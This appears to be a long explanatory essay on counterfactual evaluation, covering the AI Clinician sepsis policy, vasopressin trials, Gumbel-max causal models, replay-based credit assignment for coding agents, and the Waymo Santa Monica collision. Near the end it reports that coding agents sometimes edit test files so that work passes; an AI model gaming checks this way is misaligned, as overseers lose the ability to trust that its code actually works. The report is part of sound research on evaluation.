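Komorowski and colleagues avoided weights of zero by evaluating a softened policy, which follows the recommendation 99% of the time and picks other treatments the remaining 1%. Some patients still count for very little, so the effective sample size hardly changes. If the 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 treatments, and the doctors were equally likely to choose the recommended dose and the one they gave, a single departure from the recommendation divides a patient's weight by about 2,400.

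### Few matches and unmeasured severity

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) measured how bad the problem is in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. Their paper appeared some months before the AI Clinician was published, but it tests a very similar policy, with 750 states and the same kind of 25 treatments, on data from the same Boston hospital. Komorowski and two of his collaborators co-wrote it, so it isn't an outside critique of the system.

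Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received every treatment the learned policy recommended. These patients averaged 3.7 four-hour steps in the data, compared with 13 for all patients, because short stays are easier to match. Even a policy that always picked the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

In one estimate, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored higher than all the others, including the doctors' own. The only patients whose treatment matched this policy were those who got neither, and most of them were never very ill. Weighting is meant to correct for this, but can't if almost no severely ill patients went untreated or if the records don't show how ill patients were.

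Suppose the hospital in the example above had not recorded whether a case was mild or severe. Doctors gave the drug to half of all patients, so every patient whose treatment matched the policy being evaluated would get a weight of 2. The estimated survival rate would be 66% with the drug and 78% without it, and a system that learned from these data would withhold a drug that saves lives. The remaining records would not reveal the mistake. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can confirm that the data include everything that influenced both treatment and survival, so doctors have to judge this from their knowledge of the disease.

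In practice, their learned policies showed a related failure, tending to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so the algorithm estimated that minimal treatment, which almost none of them had received, might work better.

Gottesman and colleagues also examined the argument that the AI Clinician's advice is good because patients do best when their doses are close to the ones it recommends. They plotted death rates against the difference between actual and recommended doses for two other policies, one that picks treatments at random and one that never treats anybody. Both graphs showed the lowest death rate where the doses agreed, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable from the AI Clinician's. This pattern arises because sicker patients get larger doses and are more likely to die, while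 most recommended doses are small compared with the largest ones. The AI Clinician's graph is therefore weak evidence that its advice is good.

The recommendations were unstable. In a simpler version with 100 states, the researchers repeated the learning process on the same data and changed only the random starting point of the algorithm that groups patients. The new recommendations matched the original ones 26% of the time. The rerun baseline for training, meaning the share of recommendations that changed, was therefore about 74%. A doctor who got different advice for two similar patients would have had little reason to attribute it to the difference between them.

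In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), the AI Clinician's creators, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, reply to a separate critique by Russell Jeter and colleagues that raised some of the same points. They write that the system is nowhere near ready for use as a medical device and that evaluating a policy on other people's decisions is very difficult. They agree that the apparent success of giving no drugs comes from counting only the healthiest patients. But they argue that this can't explain the AI policy's score, because the AI policy gives more vasopressor than the doctors did. That is a fair argument against one form of the bias, but it doesn't rule out others, such as a tendency for the few matching patients to have recovered quickly.

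They also point out that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time, so the system seldom suggests anything very unusual. This is reassuring about any single dose but not about a course of treatment. If doctors choose the recommended dose 5% of the time at each of five steps, about 3 patients in 10 million will receive the recommended dose at every step.

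### When to start vasopressin

Evaluation is easier if the system makes a narrower decision. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor, for low blood pressure. Each hour, the system chooses whether to start a second drug, vasopressin, or wait. It learned from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals, and the researchers evaluated it mainly on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

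The learned rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of these patients, while doctors started it in 31%. The rule would also have started vasopressin at a lower dose of norepinephrine (a median of 0.20 µg per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 for doctors). When doctors' decisions agreed with the rule, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower than when they didn't, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients. Odds 19% lower would mean, for example, a death rate of about 35% instead of 40%.

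The records left out important facts, such as the source of the infection and how quickly doctors brought it under control. One way to judge the danger is the E-value, the strength an unrecorded factor would need in order to explain the result away. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

An odds ratio of 0.81 for a common outcome corresponds to a risk ratio of about √0.81 = 0.9, or 1.11 when inverted, so the E-value is about 1.46. An unrecorded factor could produce the whole effect if it made both agreement with the rule and survival 46% more likely. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, give the same E-value and conclude that relatively small unrecorded differences, such as in the choice of antibiotics, could influence the result. Greater severity alone is not an obvious explanation, because doctors tend to keep vasopressin for sicker patients, which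 would make the drug look worse than it is. But hospitals that start vasopressin early may also provide other care faster.

Murray and colleagues raise a different problem with the reward. The system loses 20 points for a death but gains one whenever the norepinephrine dose falls, so twenty reductions would offset a death, and a policy could score well by improving the numbers on the monitor. They also cite a pooled analysis of randomised trials that found only a small and uncertain effect of vasopressin and similar drugs on deaths (risk ratio 0.95, range 0.87 to 1.04). Those trials compared drugs, not starting times, so they don't contradict Kalimouttou and colleagues, but they make a large benefit less likely. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* draws a more cautious lesson from another study of old records, that the severity of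 the shock affects survival more than any fixed time limit for starting the drug.

### Trials that bear on the question

A randomised trial avoids bias from unmeasured severity because it assigns treatments at random. The VASSPR trial, described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*, tests vasopressin timing this way. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternate between recommending that vasopressin be started when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 µg of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute and recommending a wait until the dose reaches 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists an enrolment of 2,050 patients and a July 2026 date for completing the main measurements.

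The AI Clinician generally prefers less fluid and more vasopressor, and the ARISE FLUIDS trial provides evidence relevant to that preference. According to St Emlyn's *To squeeze or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial*, it randomly assigned 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock to restricted fluids with early vasopressors, or to more fluid with later vasopressors. A clinician commenting on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal notes that more patients in the early-vasopressor group had died by days 28 and 90, though the difference was not statistically significant. This result does not support a general shift towards vasopressors.

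Neither trial tests a learned policy. The AI Clinician might be wrong on average and still identify the patients who need less fluid, or it might be right on average but useless for choosing treatment for individuals. To find out, a hospital would have to randomly assign patients to doctors with or without the system's advice. Kalimouttou's team plans to introduce its model in clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*.

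### Why trials may not settle a single patient's case

Even a perfect trial measures only how treatments affect groups. If treatments A and B each save half of all patients, and a particular patient died on A, the trial can't show whether she would have lived on B.

In one causal model, half of all patients are strong enough to survive on either treatment and the rest die on both, so a patient who died on A would also have died on B. In another model, half of all patients have a gene that makes A work and B fail, and the other half have a gene that does the opposite, so a patient who died on A would have lived on B. Both models predict that half of each group will survive in a trial that assigns the treatments at random, so doctors could not tell which model is right from such a trial, however large it is. They would have to discover the gene, or whatever else determines who survives on each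 treatment.

Trial results do put limits on the answer, and these can be narrow when one treatment is much better. If A saves a share s_A of patients and B a share s_B, the probability that someone who died on A would have lived on B lies between

max(0, (s_B − s_A) / (1 − s_A)) and min(1, s_B / (1 − s_A))

If both shares are 0.5, the range is 0 to 1, so we can't learn anything about this patient from the trial. If B instead saves 90% of patients, the range is 0.8 to 1. Even if the 10% who die on B are all among the 50% who die on A, four fifths of those who died on A would have lived on B.

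### Gumbel-max models

Researchers who want a single answer have to choose a causal model. Michael Oberst and David Sontag proposed one in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) and tried it on simulated sepsis patients. They wanted to find individual cases where a new policy would supposedly have changed the outcome, so that doctors could judge whether that was believable.

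Suppose treatment a leads to outcome i with probability p_i(a). The model gives each outcome a random number g_i and picks the outcome with the highest total:

outcome = the i with the largest value of log p_i(a) + g_i

The numbers come from the Gumbel distribution and can be generated as g = −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. Each outcome then wins with exactly its own probability. The random numbers represent the patient's hidden circumstances, so Pearl's three steps apply. The investigator keeps only the sets of numbers that produce the recorded outcome under the recorded treatment, substitutes the probabilities for the other treatment, and checks which outcome wins.

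If A and B each save half of all patients, switching treatments does not change the totals. "Died" still has the highest total, so the model predicts that the patient who died on A would also have died on B. If B instead saves 90%, the model gives a probability of 0.8 that she would have lived, which is the lowest value consistent with the trial results.

The Gumbel-max model gives these answers because it satisfies an assumption called counterfactual stability. If a patient had outcome i under treatment a, then under treatment b she can have outcome j instead only if

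p_j(b) / p_j(a) > p_i(b) / p_i(a)

Under this assumption, the outcome changes only if the other treatment makes the new outcome more likely relative to the old one. A treatment that raises the average chance of survival could therefore never have killed somebody who survived without it. The assumption is often reasonable, but it rules out patients who would die of an allergy to a drug that helps most people.

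Stability determines the counterfactual outcome when only two outcomes are possible. In the AI Clinician's model, however, a patient can move to any of hundreds of states. The Gumbel-max model is one of many causal models that satisfy stability but would predict different states for the same patient under a treatment she did not receive.

### Bounds in place of a single answer

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, calculate a range that covers all of these models. Their method has three steps:

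1. Use the recorded histories to calculate a range for each transition probability, wide enough that all the ranges are correct together with, for example, 90% confidence.
2. For one recorded history, find the lowest and highest counterfactual probability of every transition that any permitted causal model allows.
3. Find the smallest number of changed actions that would have achieved a chosen result on average, even if the true probabilities are the least favourable ones in the range.

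The permitted models must satisfy stability and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that seeing an outcome happen can't make it less likely in the counterfactual case, and that outcomes that could have happened but didn't can't become more likely. The bounds therefore cover many causal models, but not the one in which A and B save opposite halves of the population. Without these two assumptions, the bounds often run from 0 to 1 and become even less useful over a series of steps.

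The researchers tested the method on several simulated tasks, including one in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding a fire. They used histories from a mediocre policy to estimate how the best policy would have scored in the same circumstances. The correct average score was 333.

| Information used | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 histories | 183 | 398 |
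| 100,000 histories | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 histories | 241 | 389 |
| Exact transition probabilities | 249 | 387 |

A hundredfold increase in data narrowed the range from 215 points to 148. Knowing the probabilities exactly would narrow it only to 138, and the remaining uncertainty comes from not knowing the causal model.

Lally and colleagues also compared their recommended changes with those from a Gumbel-max model, scoring both by their worst result under any permitted causal model. In another game, their changes averaged 34.6 points and the Gumbel-max changes −4.8. This comparison favours their method, which aims for the best worst case. If the Gumbel-max model were correct, their caution could lower their score. But the Gumbel-max model often underestimated how many actions would have to change. A hospital that used it to review a death might conclude that one different dose would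 have saved the patient, when other models that fit the records equally well imply that several doses would have had to change. Lally and colleagues applied their own method to sepsis but left sepsis out of the comparison because the Gumbel-max calculation took too long.

### Training on the luckiest estimate

An investigator who evaluates one policy may overestimate it by chance, but a learning algorithm that compares thousands of policies and keeps the one with the highest estimate will overestimate it almost every time, because a policy is more likely to be chosen when its estimate is too high.

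Suppose ten rare treatments each save 80% of patients in a certain state, and the records contain five patients for each treatment. The chance that all five patients on a given treatment survived is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the chance that this happened for at least one of the ten treatments is about 98%. An algorithm that picks the treatment with the best recorded survival rate will therefore almost certainly recommend one that appears never to fail.

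Adith Swaminathan and Thorsten Joachims dealt with this problem in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015), which concerns learning from the logged data of systems such as search engines. They limit the size of the weights and subtract a penalty for uncertainty. In terms of rewards, the algorithm looks for the policy π with the highest value of

V̂(π) − λ √(Var(π) / n)

where V̂(π) is the estimated value, Var(π) is how much the weighted outcomes vary between the n patients, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one policy has an estimated survival rate of 85% with a standard error of 8 points, and another has 82% with a standard error of 1 point. With λ = 1, their scores are 77 and 81, so the algorithm prefers the second policy. It stays closer to what the doctors did, because policies that depart from the records have larger and more variable weights.

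Komorowski and colleagues took a similar precaution. They built 500 versions of the AI Clinician and kept the one with the highest lower confidence limit, rather than the one with the highest estimate. If 500 equally good policies had independent errors, the highest estimate would typically exceed the truth by about three standard errors. Testing the chosen version on patients from other hospitals, as they did, removes this overestimate. Neither precaution helps with unmeasured severity, because the error it causes is the same in every sample. In the hospital that didn't record severity, the estimate from a larger sample would still favor withholding the drug, only with a narrower confidence interval.

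### When the advice changes the data

Doctors who act on a model's output can create a feedback loop, as banks can with their lending decisions. Suppose a model learns that 40% of patients with a certain blood result die, and warns doctors about anyone whose risk is above 20%. The doctors respond with early treatment, and the death rate falls to 10%. If the hospital retrains the model on the new records, it will learn that the blood result carries a 10% risk and stop warning doctors about these patients. Doctors who rely on the warnings may then start treatment too late, and the death rate can rise to 40% again.

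Akhil Vaid and colleagues used intensive care records to simulate such loops in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (2023). Models that predicted death or kidney failure became less accurate after retraining on patients whose care an earlier model had influenced. A model could also lose accuracy when a different model had changed the care, so a hospital can't prevent this just by tracking each model separately.

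The opposite loop is harder to notice because the model seems to be right. Suppose a model predicts that a group of patients will probably die whatever doctors do. Doctors stop offering them aggressive treatment, and survival in the group falls from 40% to 10%. The new records confirm the prediction, and a model retrained on them will predict even lower survival. Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse this case in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) and prove that a model can harm patients and still separate those who die from those who survive at least as well as before. A hospital that monitors only accuracy could therefore keep a harmful model and remove a useful one, such as the model whose warnings prevented the deaths it predicted.

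A system that recommends treatments can make later systems harder to train and evaluate. If doctors always follow its advice, new records will contain no patients who received anything other than the recommended treatment. The probability π₀ of every other treatment is then zero, and importance weighting can't evaluate a policy that would use one. The records would also lack the variation between doctors that the AI Clinician learned from.

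Recording the advice alongside the treatment given would at least show which decisions the system may have influenced. To learn whether the advice was good, the hospital would also have to deliberately keep some variation in treatment. Where doctors consider two treatments equally reasonable, the hospital could choose between them at random and record the probability it used. The weights would then be exact, and unmeasured severity could not affect the choice. With equal odds, half the patients would receive each treatment in a single random decision, but only 1 in 32 would receive any particular sequence of five. A hospital would therefore learn faster by testing one decision at a time, as VASSPR does with the threshold for vasopressin.

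## Rerunning a coding agent's task from an intermediate step

Developers of a coding agent can rerun a task from an earlier step, which a hospital treating sepsis cannot do. The agent's work consists mostly of files and commands on a computer they control, so they can save the computer's state before a step, restore it later, have the agent take a different action, and see whether the finished program works.

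Rerunning a task from an intermediate step is used mainly in training. Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a large program. It reads files, runs commands and edits code for up to 50 steps, and at the end a set of tests either passes or fails. From that single result, the developers have to decide which steps to encourage. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, sidesteps the problem. The model attempts the same task several times, and every step of an attempt gets the same credit:

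credit = R − R̄

Every step in an attempt gets the same credit, R − R̄, where R is 1 if the attempt passed and 0 if it failed, and R̄ is the average of R over the group. If two of eight attempts pass, every step in those two gets 0.75, including pointless detours. Every step in the other six gets −0.25, including steps that correctly located the bug. If all eight fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

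### Restoring a saved state

To work out how much credit a single step deserves, developers restart the task at that step, replace the action and let the agent continue. This works only if they restore the state that the earlier steps left. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPROUT* that if developers rewind only the conversation, it no longer matches the computer, where later edits are still on the disk. Resetting the project folder as well still leaves behind any software that the agent installed elsewhere.

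Their system saves the whole disk and the matching conversation after every turn. It doesn't save the computer's working memory, which would take too much storage, so it forbids background processes to ensure that nothing is running between turns. This excludes tasks that need a program such as a database server to stay on. *Returning to Development States* (2026) suggests that complete restoration may matter most for tasks with long-lived services, databases and caches. According to *TimeTravelContainer* (2026), an agent that can't restore such sessions efficiently must relaunch its tools from saved files, and will either try fewer alternatives or use a lot of time and memory.

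### Credit as a difference in success

Let Q(s, a) be the probability that the agent succeeds if it takes action a in state s and then continues as usual. The credit for the recorded action a, compared with an alternative a′, is

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

Suppose developers restore the state eight times with the recorded action and eight times with the alternative. The recorded action leads to success in 3 of 8 reruns and the alternative in 6 of 8. The estimated credit is 0.375 − 0.75 = −0.375, with a standard error of

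√(0.375 × 0.625 / 8 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 8) ≈ 0.23

The 95% range is about −0.83 to 0.08, which includes zero, so even 16 reruns can't establish that the recorded step was a mistake. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 42 reruns of each action.

Running each action once is too unreliable to show an investigator whether a particular step caused a failure. If the recorded action's true success rate is 0.375 and the alternative's is 0.75, the recorded action will look worse 47% of the time, equal 44% of the time and better 9% of the time. Training can use such weak comparisons because it combines thousands of them, and their errors largely cancel if they are independent and average to zero.

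### How the replay method chooses steps and alternatives

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* takes this approach with Qwen3-14B, an open language model with 14 billion parameters. For every attempt, the researchers pick up to four steps to replay. They rank the steps by

score = uncertainty × (1 + 0.6 × type)

Uncertainty measures how evenly the model spread its probabilities while writing the command. The type value is 0 for reading a file, 0.25 for running selected tests, 0.75 for other commands and 1 for an edit. An edit with an uncertainty of 0.8 scores 1.28, so it ranks above a file read with an uncertainty of 1. Steps with an uncertainty of 0.4 or less don't qualify, since the model had no serious alternative.

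The researchers restore the state and sample another action from the model, rejecting it if it matches the recorded one. The model then finishes the task with freshly sampled steps. The recorded step's credit is the result of the recorded run minus that of the alternative run, so it is −1, 0 or 1. All other steps get the ordinary GRPO credit.

In one example, the agent made an edit with a typo in an error message, and the tests failed. The alternative edit had the right wording and the tests passed, so the recorded edit got −1. GRPO would have penalized every step in the attempt.

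Most comparisons are less informative. Of 20,000 logged alternatives, 12% were invalid commands, 46% were valid but ended in failure, and 42% were valid and ended in success. The average credits reported for these groups imply that at least two thirds of all comparisons were ties. Among the rest, the recorded step nearly always won, probably because the alternatives exclude the action the model chose first.

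Spreading the replays over more steps worked better than repeating them at one step. Each attempt had four replays, and the computing budget was the same in every case. The trained model solved 36.2% of test problems when the replays covered four steps, 35.8% when they covered two, and 35.0% when all four were at one step. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be due to chance.

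### Filtering out unreliable tasks

If a task's tests sometimes fail at random, a step can get credit or blame for a result it didn't cause. The researchers therefore ran the known correct solution to every candidate task three times, with different random seeds and the tests in a different order each time. They kept a task only if the results were identical. This removed 6.8% of the candidates from the SWE-Gym collection and 9.4% of those from SWE-rebench, leaving 3,472 tasks. They also froze the versions of all downloadable software and replayed recorded responses from websites.

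Three runs reliably catch only the tasks with the most inconsistent tests. A task whose tests fail at random 10% of the time still has a 73% chance of giving the same result three times. The filter also doesn't show how the tests behave on the half-finished or unusual solutions that agents produce.

### Gains and costs

The table gives the share of problems solved on the first attempt on three benchmarks, averaged over three training runs. In SWE-TRACE, a second model scores the agent's steps against a written rubric. TSR searches among several continuations while collecting training data.

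| Training method | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Live | SWE-rebench | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 36.4% | 31.1% | 27.9% | 188 |
| GRPO with TSR | 38.0% | 32.5% | 29.1% | not given |
| SWE-TRACE | 39.1% | 33.7% | 30.2% | 233 |
| Counterfactual replay | 41.7% | 35.9% | 32.6% | 321 |
| Counterfactual replay with SWE-TRACE | 44.9% | 38.8% | 35.4% | not given |

The standard deviation across training runs was 0.4 to 1.2 points, so the gain of about 5 points over GRPO is unlikely to be due to chance. In a separate test with eight attempts per problem, replay also raised the share of problems solved on all eight attempts from 18.7% to 23.9%.

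Replay used 71% more computing time than GRPO, which could have explained the gain. To check, the researchers trained with GRPO for as long as replay had taken, about 40 hours on eight GPUs, and it reached only 36.7% on SWE-bench Verified. But replay's advantage depends on restoration taking little computing time. In single runs with a smaller budget, replay led by 2.8 points with its actual computing time, and by 1.4 points if saving, restoring and replaying took twice as long. If they took four times as long, replay fell 0.2 points behind.

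Another experiment tested whether the benefit comes from the credit or just from having extra attempts to choose from. The researchers made the same replays but used them to replace failed recorded attempts with successful alternatives. This method reached 34.4%, compared with 33.3% for GRPO and 36.2% for replay-based credit on the same budget.

Liu and colleagues train the model on the alternative branches. When both first attempts at a task fail, the model reads the test results, picks earlier points to resume from and writes the first new step for each. This addresses GRPO's problem with tasks on which every attempt fails. Qwen3.8-27B trained this way solved 84.3% of problems on one benchmark, compared with 74.5% after GRPO, and each training step took 39.5% less time than with GRPO. On two other benchmarks, GRPO left the model worse than before any of this training, while their method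 improved it. However, a continuation steered by test results differs from the recorded one in more than a single step, so its success isn't a clean measure of what that step contributed.

*SWE-MILE* (2026) reruns the tests on a separate copy of the program after each change to the code and rewards progress, without trying alternative steps. Running the tests takes much less compute than finishing the task again, but it shows only what a step achieved, not whether another step would have achieved more.

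### Errors in the replay

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* added deliberate errors to its replays by replacing the outputs of some replayed steps with outputs drawn at random from recorded reruns. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved after training.

| Replayed steps with altered output | One alternative per step | Average of two alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.2% | 36.6% |
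| 5% | 35.6% | 36.0% |
| 10% | 34.8% | 35.4% |

GRPO scored 33.4% on the same budget, so replay kept some advantage even at 10%. But every figure comes from one training seed, and in the full-length runs the choice of seed alone moved scores by 0.6 to 0.8 points, as much as most of the differences in this table. Averaging two alternatives also raised the score by 0.4 points without added noise, so the extra sample may not have done much to reduce the effect of the noise in particular.

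The researchers warn that averaging can't remove a systematic bias. Suppose a task needs a running database, and the computer is restored without it running. Every alternative then fails, and every successful recorded step gets a credit of 1, however poor it was. The noise in the experiment was roughly symmetrical and shifted the average credit by only 0.01 to 0.02, so the mild decline in the table doesn't apply to a fault like this one. Rerunning the recorded steps from the restored state would reveal the fault, because they would fail too.

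### Keeping the recorded luck

A fresh rerun differs from the recording in its luck as well as in the changed step. For two results X and Y,

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

If the same luck affects both sets of runs, their covariance is positive and the comparison is more precise. In the example with success rates of 3/8 and 6/8, sharing luck could at best cut the standard error from 0.23 to 0.17. Sharing luck helps far more when luck causes most of the variation.

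Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) study such cases in *Look Back*. An ordinary world model predicts what will happen after an action. Their counterfactual world model also uses what actually happened to predict how the outcome would have differed under another action, given the same chance events. For example, if a player stood still and hit a cactus, the model should show the player jumping over that cactus instead of generating a new landscape.

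They build the model in two ways. With a simulator, they train on pairs of runs that share the same random numbers. With only ordinary recordings, they train a network that turns random noise into the next video frame. They then work backwards to the noise that would have produced the recorded frame, and generate the frame again from that noise with a different action. These are Pearl's three steps, with the noise representing the hidden circumstances.

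The training method generates three altered runs for each recorded run. Each of the four runs receives credit equal to its total reward minus the average total reward of the other three. The comparison method does the same with fresh runs.

Their simplest test shows where the benefit comes from. The agent sees a number c and should answer with the same number, a = c. It loses (c − a − u)² points, where u is random. This multiplies out to

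(c − a)² − 2u(c − a) + u²

The last term, u², depends only on luck, and it cancels when both runs share u. If u has a standard deviation of 10, the standard deviation of u² is about 141, while that of the middle term is only 20 for an answer that is off by 1. As the researchers increased the noise, the methods that used fresh runs quickly got worse, and the method that used shared luck learned faster and more steadily.

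They also used Chrome's dinosaur game, in which the player jumps or ducks to avoid randomly placed obstacles. The table gives averages and standard deviations over 15 training runs.

| Source of the other runs | Collisions per obstacle | Survival time |
|---|---|---|
| Game, new obstacles | 7.3% ± 14.2 | 103.6 ± 29.0 |
| Game, same obstacles | 3.3% ± 0.4 | 113.9 ± 7.9 |
| World model, new obstacles | 7.9% ± 14.1 | 97.5 ± 28.2 |
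| Counterfactual model, same obstacles | 3.8% ± 1.2 | 109.0 ± 18.9 |

The 4-point difference between the averages in the first two rows has a standard error of about 3.7, so it could be due to chance. The standard deviation for training runs with new obstacles is twice their average, which suggests that a few of them went badly wrong. Shared luck seems to have prevented this, which is a clearer benefit than the difference in averages.

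Kim and colleagues also prove that any causal model gives the right learning signal on average if it reproduces the environment's probabilities and computes its own counterfactuals exactly. The ambiguity that prevents a verdict on a single sepsis patient therefore doesn't bias the training, though a poor choice of model makes individual comparisons noisier. A learned model with errors can still introduce bias.

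In filtered coding tasks, the environment adds little randomness. Most of the remaining randomness comes from the agent's own later choices, which both *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* and Kim and colleagues resample. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) holds those fixed as well. In that study, an operator tells a language model in plain words how to set up a mobile phone network. The model configures the network and reports the results, and the operator then wonders what would have happened with a different instruction.

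The random draws used to generate the model's words are recorded, so the researchers reused them with the new instruction. They had no record of the network's random conditions, such as signal fading, so they trained a neural network to infer them from the observed performance and fed its estimate to a simplified simulator. To get the correct answers, they used a more detailed simulator in place of a real network and reran it with the new instruction and the same random seed.

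Across 100 test cases, the average error in predicted data speeds was 0.15 with the inferred conditions, 0.28 for a fresh run on the detailed simulator and 0.33 for a fresh run on the simplified one. For delays, the errors were 0.35, 0.52 and 0.60, in the same order. GPT-4 judged the report based on inferred conditions closest to the correct one in 92% of cases. In the other 8%, it chose the report from a fresh run on the detailed simulator.

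A fresh run of the better simulator was less accurate than a reconstruction on the worse one, because only the reconstruction was designed to match the random events in the recorded run. Fresh runs are still better for an operator who wants to know how the new instruction would usually perform. The reconstruction also became less accurate as the researchers simplified the simulator further. Farzaneh and colleagues can supply several candidate reports with a guaranteed chance that at least one is right, but they first need cases with known correct answers, which a live network can't provide.

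### When the tests are wrong

All these methods of training coding agents reward whatever passes the tests. If the tests reject good work, the methods will assign credit incorrectly, even with a perfectly restored environment and unlimited reruns.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) suggests how often this may happen. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs and feature requests from public software projects, and experts had already reviewed it to remove bad tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required specific details that a correct solution doesn't need. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description never mentioned.

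One task is to change a program that draws diagrams of code so that it takes account of type hints, which are notes about what kind of data a function expects. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description. Suppose an agent writes a correct solution with a function called `read_hints`, and the tests fail. In the replay, the agent happens to choose `get_annotation`, and the tests pass. The recorded step gets a credit of −1, and the agent learns that its correct work was a mistake. More reruns would only make developers more confident in this incorrect credit. The three-run filter wouldn't remove the task either, because the reference solution uses `get_annotation` and passes every time.

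The audit doesn't show how common such false comparisons are in training. OpenAI chose problems that were difficult for a strong model, and flawed tests can make a problem difficult, so the rate for all 500 is probably lower, though the 82 or so flawed problems put it at 16% or more. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* used SWE-bench Verified only to measure results, and trained on other tasks. But those tasks also come from public software projects and use the projects' own tests, and the researchers filtered them for consistency, not for whether the tests accept correct solutions.

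OpenAI's audit also casts doubt on scores, because all the leading models it tested could reproduce some of the benchmark's problems or solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them recalled the release notes that mention the parameter the tests required. Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain replay's advantage over GRPO, since both started from the same model and replay led by nearly as much on SWE-rebench problems collected after April 2025. OpenAI recommended using SWE-bench Pro instead, but the news site NeuronFeed reports that a later OpenAI audit found serious flaws in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks.

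Bad code can also pass the tests. An agent may edit the tests instead of fixing the program, and if nobody notices, the replay will credit the step that made the edit. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* checked for altered test files and found them in 6.7% of failures after GRPO and 6.6% after replay, so better credit assignment made almost no difference to this share. The paper recommends stronger tests and a second check that judges the code without running it.

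Developers could look for overly strict tests by including changes that shouldn't affect the result, much as auditors swap the name on a résumé. They would rename a function throughout a passing solution and run the tests again. Renaming `get_annotation` would make the solution fail, even though the program would still draw the same diagrams.

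## Comparing a robotaxi in a collision with a simulated human driver

Investigators can't rerun a real collision the way developers can restore a coding agent's computer and rerun its task. To find out whether another driver would have done better than a robotaxi, they have to rebuild the scene in a simulator and put a simulated driver in the robotaxi's place. The result depends on how that driver behaves and when it takes over.

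### The Santa Monica collision

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Jaguar operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that determines the causes of transport accidents, published preliminary facts in March. According to its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school, then turned left and drove north with nobody inside.

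Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and later reported minor injuries. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

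The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened its own investigation on 28 January. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The agency is examining whether the car drove with appropriate caution in those surroundings and kept to the speed limits.

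Neither investigation appears to have produced a finding yet. In early September 2026, the NTSB said all aspects of the crash were still under investigation. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report of 9 November carried by The Straits Times, mentions NHTSA's Santa Monica investigation but gives no outcome.

Waymo published its own comparison within days of the crash. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and it slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. In the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo didn't state the simulated driver's reaction time, how hard that driver braked, or how far away the car was when the girl came into view.

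### Replacing one driver at a time

Waymo had developed the method on older crashes. In 2021 its researchers studied fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They used police reports to work out how each vehicle had moved before the impact, rebuilt the scene in a simulator, and replaced one of the human drivers with Waymo's software. *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes 91 such simulations based on 72 crashes.

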